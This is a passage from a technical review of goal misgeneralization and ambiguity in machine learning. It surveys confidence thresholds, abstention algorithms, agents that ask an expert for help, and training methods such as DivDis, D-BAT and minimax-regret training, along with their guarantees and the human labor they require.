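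In the logistic example, a threshold on $|z|$ between 8 and 10 would work, because the distinguishing inputs all have $|z|=8$ and the training inputs all have $|z|=10$. But this depends on the proxy, $b$, always having the same size. Suppose the size of $b$ varies evenly between 2 and 4, and the weights are still $(1,3)$. Then $|z|$ ranges from 7 to 13 on ordinary inputs and from 5 to 11 on distinguishing ones. A threshold low enough to accept every ordinary input also accepts two thirds of the distinguishing inputs, and one high enough to reject every distinguishing input also rejects two thirds of the ordinary ones. In the tank parable, the model would be more confident about a Soviet tank under a very dark sky than about many of its training photographs.

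A developer could instead train a second model to predict when the first one will be wrong. Rabanser and Papernot use this to test a classifier's confidence scores. If the second model finds mistakes that the scores miss, the scores could rank the classifier's predictions better. But in the logistic example, the first model makes no mistakes on the training distribution, so the second model would have no errors to learn from and the first model's scores would pass the test.

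### Why some networks grow more confident far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common kind of network, become more confident on unusual inputs rather than less. The units in a ReLU network output zero for negative values and pass positive values through unchanged. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the score for every label is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

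The proof follows an input $x$ as someone multiplies it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$:

1. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the input $\alpha x$ stays in one region forever.
2. Within that region, each label's score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows.
3. Unless two labels have exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, and the top label's probability approaches 1.

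This holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two labels depend on the input in the same way within a region. The logistic model behaves similarly. Its logit on the input $(\alpha,-3\alpha)$ is $-8\alpha$, so raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 changes the logit from −8 to −80. Temperature scaling slows this growth by a constant factor but doesn't stop it. Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option based on the network's output won't catch these inputs either.

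Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose scores fade to zero as inputs move away from the training examples. Far from the data, these networks give every label nearly the same probability, so high confidence there depends on the network's design. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel brightness is bounded. For images, Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every label on random noise. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs with little effect on accuracy.

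Later work changed the networks themselves. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that averaging over a Gaussian distribution of weights keeps a two-label classifier's confidence below a fixed limit, however far the input is from the data. In the logistic example with $s=5$, that limit is about 80%. The limit exists because the logit and its uncertainty both grow in proportion to the distance. But if the limit is close to 100%, the model can still be overconfident. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds features whose uncertainty grows faster than the logit, so that confidence falls to even odds far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps a single set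 of weights and adds an extra class, whose probability dominates far from the data.

None of this determines what happens on distinguishing inputs, which need not be far from the data. For example, the input $(1,-3)$ is as far from the origin as the training input $(1,3)$.

### An agent that can ask for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence thresholds on an agent that had learned the wrong goal in CoinRun, the video game where Langosco and colleagues had found goal misgeneralization. The agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 10 if it reaches a coin without hitting a monster or running out of time. In training, the coin is always at the far right, beside a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the rewards equally well. At test time, the coin is at a random place in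 the level.

The researchers trained one agent on the ordinary levels with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained another agent, the expert, on levels with the coin moved. At each step of a test level, the first agent either chose its own action or asked the expert to choose one.

To determine when to ask, they compared five measures of confidence, all taken from the agent's scores for its possible actions:

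- the highest probability of any action
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action the agent had randomly drawn
- the logit of that action
- the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly

They set the thresholds from values recorded in training. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of the training values, which happened on about 20% of steps. They ran each experiment on 1,000 seeds, each generating a different level, and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

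Asking for help always did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and the five measures performed about equally well. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself, as the logistic example would suggest. Where the two goals diverge, "go right" still determines the next action, so the agent has no reason to be unsure what to do. At the wall, "go right" no longer determines what to do next. In training, the level ended when the agent reached the coin there, so it never had to choose an action after arriving.

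Asking the expert for help was useful, but an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than one that used any of the confidence measures to decide when to ask. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests spread the expert's help over the whole level, including the part before the agent reaches the coin, when help can still prevent the mistake.

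They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns a compact region around familiar inputs and flags anything far outside it. It did only slightly better than the confidence measures when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels. It did about as well as random asking when applied to the agent's internal features. In that case, the agent asked throughout the level, but its requests had no visible connection to the coin.

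To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the test levels themselves, each of which learned when to hand control to the expert. A real developer couldn't do this before deployment, so the results are only a benchmark. One program received the raw image and the other received the first agent's internal features. Both did far better than random asking, but they asked in different places:

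| What the program received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The program learned to ask at the coin when it was given the raw image. When it was given the agent's features instead, it ignored the coin and learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. In training, going right was enough to get the reward, so the agent had no need to detect the coin.

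In the logistic example, this is like learning the weights $(0,10/3)$. The logit then has magnitude 10 on both ordinary and distinguishing inputs, and no threshold or rescaling can separate them, because the model's output no longer depends on the intended feature. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect, because a program that fails to use a feature may have found an easier strategy, and the study doesn't report a direct attempt to read the coin's position from the agent's features.

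The study dates from October 2024 and covers one game. Its agent learned only from the game, and its expert was another trained agent that was always available and gave one action at a time. The researchers varied how often the agent asked for help but did not penalize it for asking. The result is good evidence that a confidence threshold can fail in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other systems.

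Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Even this small share of distinguishing inputs gave the agent an incentive to detect the coin.

### Agents in other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. It tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, this time with a penalty for each request. No method was best in more than 3 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence measures did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, so their failure in the 2024 study doesn't mean that confidence is always the worst signal.

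Danesh and colleagues also trained programs with access to the test conditions. In 15 of the 19 environments, programs that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This agrees with the CoinRun result that an agent trained to act alone may not retain the information it needs to know when to ask. But their version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels without moving the coin. Harder obstacles test an agent's capability, and its confidence may well fall when it struggles with them. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the goal is ambiguous.

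Another possible warning sign is erratic behavior. If an agent dithered whenever its possible goals diverged, an observer could notice without measuring its confidence. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found little sign of this. They trained agents to find an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the agents to pursue another object. Finally, they tested each of 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing it in new mazes with two objects and recording which one it reached first.

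Training did not specify how an agent should choose between objects such as a red ring and a blue cross. The agents still chose consistently enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than color, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. A feature that an agent already valued could also prevent it from learning to value another feature of its new target, much as the larger proxy gets most of the weight in the logistic example.

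Brown and Young's results suggest that an agent with an ambiguous goal can act as if the goal were settled, though they didn't measure the agents' confidence. It is hard to predict from the task alone which goal an agent will settle on. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color counted for more than shape.

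### Abstaining when most of the data contain a shortcut

In image and text datasets, a shortcut usually works for most of the examples but not all. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five datasets of this kind. In each, a feature that shouldn't matter goes along with the label:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Shortcut |
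|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color | Gender |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | A chest tube or other device |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | A mention of Christianity |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are logically related | Negation words |

The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and shortcut, then raised the confidence threshold for answering to see how accuracy changed in each group. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. But on CelebA, accuracy fell in the group where it was already lowest, because the model was more confident in its wrong answers there than in its right ones. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

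On MultiNLI, accuracy improved in every group, but by different amounts. When the model answered only half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Measuring confidence with dropout gave similar results.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model reading chest X-rays can detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed. A hospital that sends only low-confidence scans to a radiologist could miss these patients even though the software's average accuracy had improved.

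To explain these patterns, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which equals the confidence when the answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Confidence here runs from 0, for even odds, upward. At a threshold $\tau$, the model is right on inputs with a margin of at least $\tau$ and wrong on those with a margin of $-\tau$ or less. Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, and those in another group have mean +0.5:

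| Threshold $\tau$ | Accuracy with mean margin −0.5 | Accuracy with mean margin +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answer) | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 2 | 9% | 91% |

Raising the confidence threshold removes the inputs with margins near zero and leaves those in the two tails. If most of a group's margins are negative, wrong answers make up a growing share of those that remain. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, the accuracy before any abstention determines whether abstaining helps or hurts. A model that follows a shortcut is usually wrong where the shortcut fails, so a confidence threshold is most likely to do harm there.

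Abstaining improved accuracy in every group when the model was trained with a method that made accuracy similar across groups. The method requires a group label for each training example, so the developer must already know about the shortcut and have examples where it fails.

The datasets are easier than complete ambiguity because some of their training examples contradict the shortcut, but a few such examples don't always lead a model to the right rule. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models relied almost entirely on a shortcut when it was simple, such as the brightness of a background, and their accuracy dropped steeply on images where the shortcut failed. Many of these models still classified all of the contrary training images correctly because they had overfitted. A model can therefore fit examples that contradict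 the shortcut and still use the shortcut on new inputs.

### Ambiguous requests to language models

A language model faces a problem much like goal ambiguity when a user asks an unclear question, because the user usually means something definite. For example, someone who asks what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word", a question from the AmbigQA dataset, may want "anagram" or "dyslexia". A model that considers only one reading may be confident in an answer to the wrong question.

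Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared ambiguity with other reasons for uncertainty in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, and another accepts any of several answers, such as the name of either side in the English Civil War. The third leaves out information the model needs, so the right response is to ask for clarification.

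Three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions correctly. When the question was ambiguous, they overwhelmingly picked one reading and answered with apparent confidence. The rate may not hold for the strongest current models, which are far larger.

Goloburda and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty scores could identify the bad responses. No method was best in every case. Scores that combined token probabilities with agreement between repeated answers worked best on single-answer questions. Agreement was less useful when several answers were acceptable, because different answers could all be right. For ambiguous questions, asking the model to state its confidence worked well, especially with the larger models.

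*Position*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty scores for language models, argues that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not whether they are correct. They therefore miss errors that the model repeats every time. They also miss repeated misreadings, because if a model always interprets a request the same way, its answers will agree even if the user meant something else.

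Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of a model's predicted probabilities can separate its ignorance from real variation in the answer. For any prediction over $K$ possible answers, the true probabilities might match the predicted ones exactly, in which case the model's regret is zero. Or the correct answer might always be the one the model considers least likely. That answer has a predicted probability of at most $1/K$, so the regret under log loss is at least $\ln K$. Any score computed from the prediction is the same in both cases.

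The study tested this on questions with several valid answers and estimated how likely each answer should be from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, the estimates were 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. Existing scores did little better than chance at ranking the questions by the model's true regret. The study deliberately leaves out ambiguity that a clarifying question could resolve, so it supports the mathematical point more than any claim about unclear requests.

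Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that uncertainty scores predicted errors well on clear questions and much less well on ambiguous ones. They also tested whether the scores could detect the ambiguity itself, measured by the probability that an ambiguous question gets a higher score than a clear one, where 0.5 is chance. On AmbigQA, with Llama 3.1, six common scores reached only 0.54 or 0.55, while simple classifiers using the model's internal features reached 0.71 and 0.73.

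The model's features therefore held information about the ambiguity that its output hardly showed. The CoinRun agent's features, by contrast, apparently left out the coin. But on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions of which about 16% are ambiguous, the internal features did no better than the ordinary scores. Detecting ambiguity from the features also requires training on questions that someone has already marked as ambiguous or clear.

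Staliūnaitė and colleagues predicted errors better by treating ambiguous and clear questions separately. But their test counts an answer as correct if it fits any valid reading of the question, so a model that answered "dyslexia" would be marked correct even if the user wanted "anagram".

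## What can replace a confidence threshold, and at what cost?

Any replacement for a confidence threshold has to add information about the other goals that fit the training data. One option is to train additional models that follow those goals. Another is to check each batch of new inputs against a whole class of hypotheses. A third is to change the training data so that the wrong goals no longer fit it.

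### Training models to disagree

Training several networks from different random starting weights may not reveal the alternatives, because all of the networks can learn the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train for disagreement directly. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output "heads", which are separate classifiers that share the same internal features. It has two stages:

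1. Each head learns to label the training examples correctly. Meanwhile, a penalty pushes the heads toward statistically independent predictions on a set of unlabeled inputs from deployment.
2. The program finds the unlabeled inputs on which the heads differ most and asks a person to label a few of them. It then keeps the head that got the most right.

The penalty is the mutual information between the heads' predictions. Suppose the unlabeled tank photographs contain all four combinations of tank type and weather equally often. If both heads use brightness, their mutual information is 0.69 nats. If one uses brightness and the other uses tank type, it is zero. The penalty also discourages a second head that uses brightness but reverses the first head's answer on every unlabeled photograph, because their mutual information is again 0.69 nats. Rewarding disagreement alone would not discourage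 this, since the two heads disagree completely.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which every training photograph showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. With two independently trained networks, accuracy in the worst group was 35%. Using labels to pick the better of the two raised that only to 36%, because neither had learned to recognize the birds. DivDis reached 82%. On this dataset and a similar version of CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels from the new distribution did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

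DivDis did not always do better. On the ordinary version of CelebA, where some training examples contradict the shortcut, its worst-group accuracy was 55%. An earlier method reached 81% when the researchers tuned it using group labels, but only 41% when they tuned it without them.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. In their method, D-BAT, the first model learns in the usual way. The second also learns to fit the training data, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabeled inputs. For two labels, the penalty on an input is

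$$-\log\left(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities. If both give label 0 a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 3.9. If the second gives label 0 a probability of 0.01 instead, it is about 0.02.

The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training and of the better D-BAT model, which the researchers chose using validation data. In the first three rows, the shortcut predicted every training label.

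| Task and shortcut | Unlabeled inputs resemble the test inputs | Unlabeled inputs come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, with color as the shortcut | 12% → 90% | 27% → 90% |
| Coats and dresses, with an attached digit | 53% → 95% | 53% → 89% |
| Cars and trucks, with an attached digit | 50% → 73% | 50% → 58% |
| Tumors in images from a new hospital | 80% → 93% | 80% → 89% |
| Household and office objects in a new visual style | 50% → 51% | 52% → 52% |

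The third row shows how much D-BAT depends on the unlabeled inputs. It beat guessing by 23 percentage points when those inputs were images of cars and trucks, but by only 8 when they were images of frogs, cats and other things.

As in the logistic example, averaging models that disagree lowers their confidence. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this by training ensembles of four models on five classes of image, then showing them unfamiliar images. Ordinary ensembles often gave their top answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on familiar images, at 91.2% compared with 92%. However, the unfamiliar images belonged to none of the five classes, so the experiment tested novelty detection.

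Unlabeled inputs can also introduce a new shortcut. If all the unlabeled tank photographs contained snow, the second model could still use brightness but reverse its answer whenever it detected snow. It would fit the training data and disagree with the first model on every unlabeled photograph without learning anything about tanks. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling labeled inputs from unlabeled ones is easier than learning a different feature.

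### Guarantees on unfamiliar inputs

DivDis and D-BAT are not guaranteed to find the intended hypothesis. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves limits on errors and abstentions even if an adversary chooses the new inputs. The limits hold if the true rule belongs to a known class and stays the same after training. The learner has $n$ labeled training examples and sees $n$ unlabeled new inputs before it decides which to answer.

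Their algorithm, Rejectron, begins with a classifier $h$ that fits the training data. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, counting only those that $h$ would still answer.
2. If there is one, abstain wherever it disagrees with $h$, and search again.
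3. If there is none, stop and answer the remaining inputs with $h$.

Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. When the algorithm stops, it gives wrong answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs. If the share were larger, the true rule would meet the search criteria, and the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm rejects few familiar inputs because it never rejects a training example.

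For new inputs drawn from a deployment distribution $Q$, the error rate is at most $2\varepsilon^*$, and the rejection rate on inputs from the training distribution $P$ is at most $\varepsilon^*$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and $d$ is the VC dimension. For threshold rules and $\delta=0.05$, 10,000 examples of each kind limit errors to about 19% and rejections of familiar inputs to about 9%. With a million, the limits are about 2% and 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

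No such fixed limit on rejections can hold in deployment, because the learner may need to reject many unfamiliar inputs. The deployment rejection rate is at most the rate on familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. This distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. If 40% of deployment inputs are distinguishing inputs that never occur in training, and the rest follow the training distribution, the distance is 0.4.

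Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, keep most of these assumptions but give each abstention a fixed cost $c$. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain by minimizing the worst loss that any hypothesis in the version space could imply on the new inputs. Its expected loss is at most

$$c\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance. For threshold rules with $c=0.1$, a distance of 0.4 and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.043. A learner that already knew which inputs were unfamiliar, and abstained only on those, would lose 0.04 from abstaining. The second term shrinks faster than Goldwasser and colleagues' bound because the algorithm doesn't need a separate limit on rejections of familiar inputs. It only has to minimize the combined loss on the inputs it receives.

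Both algorithms need a batch of deployment inputs in advance, which may be unrealistic for an agent that acts immediately. Goel and colleagues avoid this requirement with a learner that receives inputs one at a time and can abstain without penalty on those that the adversary inserts. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its errors plus its abstentions on ordinary inputs grow at most in proportion to $d^2\log T$ over $T$ inputs. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, they prove a weaker bound, proportional to $\sqrt{T\log T}$, for classes with a VC dimension of 1. (The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* corrects some inaccuracies in the proofs.) The main drawback is that the learner must see the correct label after every input, including those it answered.

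### Training on the inputs that distinguish the goals

Abstaining leaves the ambiguity in place until someone supplies an answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead try to remove it during training by searching for levels, such as mazes, in which the agent does badly. An agent's regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would earn on a level and the reward the agent earns. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, while minimax-regret training minimizes regret on the worst distribution of levels an adversary could choose.

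Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner misses a reward of 1 in each of them. Its average reward is only 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best may produce this mouse. Minimax-regret training that stops within 0.02 of its own optimum could not produce it, because an adversary could choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, which would raise the mouse's average regret to 1.

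Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. But with ordinary training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can be within $\varepsilon$ of the best whenever distinguishing levels make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training.

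The experiments used three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from none to 10%, with runs on distinguishing levels alone for comparison. In two of the games, agents with ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless the share was around 10%. In the third, they learned the right goal at 1%. The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained agents on them more often. In the game with cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal when the share was 1%. The most advanced method also made small changes to stored levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games at every positive share, down to one level in 100,000.

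That exact calculation used a program written for each game. Without it, the methods estimated regret from the best reward the agent had earned on a level. In a game about collecting keys and opening chests, the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance, so the estimates were misleading, and the most advanced search method did worse than ordinary training. If training contained no distinguishing levels, the search could find them only if its changes to existing levels could create them.

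The method also requires a correct reward on distinguishing levels. Suppose a programmer rewards the mouse for reaching the top-left corner, because the cheese was always there. When the cheese moves, a mouse that goes to the corner still gets the full reward and has no regret, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare situations and suggest treating the goal as uncertain in those cases. Minimax regret is therefore a good remedy when the designer can state the goal but the training levels seldom test it, though it can't determine what the designer wants in a situation the designer never considered.

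### When the true goal is not in the class

The guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues, Kalai and Kanade, and Goel and colleagues all assume that the hypothesis class contains the true rule. For human goals this is a strong assumption, since nobody can list every hypothesis about what people want. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes this assumption for KWIK learning, where the learner must either be accurate or output "I don't know". In the agnostic version, the best hypothesis in the class can be only approximately right. Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient agnostic learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

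Taylor and colleagues warn that this extension of KWIK may need exponentially many labels, even for linear hypotheses. With 20 features and exact observations, a linear learner abstains at most 20 times, but a label count that doubled with every feature would exceed a million.

In the earlier path example, the agent calculated the cost of an edge with features $(0,1,1)$ by subtracting one observed cost from another, 3 − 1 = 2. If every true cost can differ from the linear rule by up to 0.1, this result can be off by up to 0.3, with 0.2 coming from the two observations and 0.1 from the new edge. Calculations that combine many observations can be much further off, so the learner may have to ask about inputs that it could otherwise have worked out.

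Access to an optimal expert doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a case where the expert's policy lies outside the learner's class, but some policy in the class earns just as much reward. The learner may still need a number of queries at least proportional to a measure of the class's complexity.

One reply is that a nearly correct class may be good enough. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a class whose best rule has an error rate of at most $\eta$ in both training and deployment. Rejectron's errors and rejections are then nearly as low as any algorithm can guarantee, but that limit is proportional to $\sqrt\eta$. When $\eta$ is 1%, $\sqrt\eta$ is 10%, and lowering $\sqrt\eta$ to 1% requires an $\eta$ of 0.01%. The guarantee also applies only if the class is nearly correct in deployment, and a class of proxy goals can be perfect in training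 but badly wrong afterward.

Taylor and colleagues want a learner to notice patterns that none of its hypotheses can explain. A simple precaution is to check some of the answers the learner gives confidently, as well as those it refers to a person. In the earlier example, where one answer in six was wrong because the true goal was outside the class, checking 17 random answers would find an error about 95% of the time. An error on an input where all the surviving hypotheses agreed would show that the class was too narrow.

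### When the learner asks too often

Widening the hypothesis class to include the true goal can make the learner abstain far more often, and with linear classifiers a unanimity rule could abstain on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Kivinen's result that a learner that must never err needs exponentially many examples, even to learn rectangles from uniformly distributed inputs.

Kalai and Kanade's rule avoids this by considering how much loss a single alternative could cause if it were true. Suppose there are 100 new inputs and 100 alternatives to the current classifier, and each alternative disagrees with the classifier on exactly one input, a different one for each. A unanimity rule abstains on all 100 inputs, for an average loss of 0.1 if $c=0.1$. But only one hypothesis can be true, so answering every input would cause at most one error, for an average loss of at most 0.01, and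 their algorithm would answer them all. If a single alternative disagreed on 40 of the inputs, the algorithm would abstain on those 40, because answering them could add 0.4 to the average loss, while abstaining would add only 0.04.

Rejectron ignores small disagreements for the same reason, but it starts abstaining if an adversary exploits one. In the class of 1,000 rules that each give label 1 to a different input, any two rules disagree on only two inputs. If test inputs are spread evenly, those two make up 0.2% of the test set, which is below $\varepsilon=0.01$, so the algorithm answers. If one unseen input made up 5% of the test set, an alternative rule would disagree on at least that 5%, and the algorithm would abstain there. Like the KWIK learner that may err once, these abstention rules give up the guarantee that every answer is right. A designer who can't accept even one catastrophic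 error may have to let the system ask questions frequently.

Hypotheses can also disagree often because they differ on things that don't matter, as with the learner whose queries about wind come before its queries about brains. DivDis reduces the problem by treating hypotheses as equivalent if they give the same answers on all the unlabeled deployment inputs, so no query about wind is needed if the wind never changes in those inputs. But a head may still depend on wind that does change, and nothing in the method identifies wind as unimportant.

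Better questions can reduce the number a learner needs to ask. The learner that asked about 10,000 features one at a time needed about 5,000 questions on average to find the one that mattered. It could instead describe a case where half of the features have changed and ask whether the case is still acceptable. If it isn't, the important feature is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeatedly halving the list this way finds the feature in at most 14 questions. However, the first few questions would describe bizarre cases with thousands of changes, which a person might be unable to judge. The calculation also assumes that the features matter independently of one another.

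### When the model lacks the relevant feature

Two models can disagree about a coin or a tank only if at least one of them responds to it. The CoinRun agent's features apparently left out the coin, so adding heads to those fixed features would probably not have revealed the intended goal. Pagliardini and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier method that extracted features with a fixed, pre-trained network, because no classifier that uses the network's output can recover a feature the network has discarded.

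More data may not make up for a model that lacks a relevant variable. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) shows that in linear regression, the error from starting with the wrong average values for the weights falls toward zero as data arrive, but some of the error from a missing feature remains however much data the learner receives. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about Bayesian classifiers. A tank classifier with a variable for how much the light level matters could automatically become uncertain about a Soviet tank under cloud, but the hard part is having the right variables.

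The search for disagreement can address this problem by changing the features. D-BAT trains each model separately from the raw input, so training pushes the second model to detect whatever the first one ignored. In DivDis the heads share features, but the penalty for dependence between heads also trains the shared part of the network. Minimax-regret training pushes an agent to detect the cheese, because an agent that ignores it loses reward whenever the cheese moves. None of these methods helps if the input leaves out the relevant fact, for example if the agent's camera doesn't show the cheese.

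### What the person has to do

All of these methods rely on human work, but they require it at different times and in different amounts:

| Method | What it needs besides the training data | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Unlabeled deployment inputs that separate the features | Label a small set once, usually 16 inputs in the experiments |
| Rejectron, or Kalai and Kanade's rule | A batch of deployment inputs and a class with the true rule | Handle every rejected case |
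| Goel and colleagues' learner | A class with the true rule | Give the correct label after every input |
| Minimax-regret training | A simulator that can produce distinguishing levels | Specify a reward that is correct on all of those levels |

Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases a day, 40% of them distinguishing, and a person needs one minute for each case. Referring all the distinguishing cases would take about 67 hours of work a day, which is more than eight people working full time. Labeling 16 well-chosen cases would take 16 minutes. Labeling is clearly preferable if a few labels are enough to choose the right head. But once DivDis has picked a head, that head answers every input, so any new ambiguity will go unreported unless the developer runs the method again.

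Lee and colleagues also suggest a way to choose between heads without labels for new inputs. For each head, a program highlights the part of an image that most affects its answer. In one experiment, each image combined a digit with a picture of a vehicle, and the two heads gave the same answer while relying on different halves. A person who knew that the vehicle was the relevant half could choose the right head from a single training image. This method is quick, but it works only when the competing features are in visibly different places.

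People also mislabel inputs. If a person is wrong 5% of the time, using one of their labels to choose between two heads that disagree picks the wrong head 5% of the time. Choosing the head that matches most of the labels on three inputs where the heads disagree reduces this to about 0.7%, if the mistakes are independent. The extra labels don't help if the person always misunderstands the same kind of case, like the engineer who overlooks a subtle bug.

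Privacy rules may prohibit anyone from labeling the new data. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on public messages and used on private ones. Rejectron can still abstain there because it needs only unlabeled inputs from the new data, but a method that resolves the ambiguity by asking for labels on those messages could not be used.

Abstaining also burdens the people whose cases the system rejects. If a face classifier's training data contain mostly light-skinned faces, the system may reject dark-skinned faces far more often, so those people wait longer or get no service. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense. The designer then pays once for the missing examples, rather than leaving the same group to bear the burden each time the system abstains.
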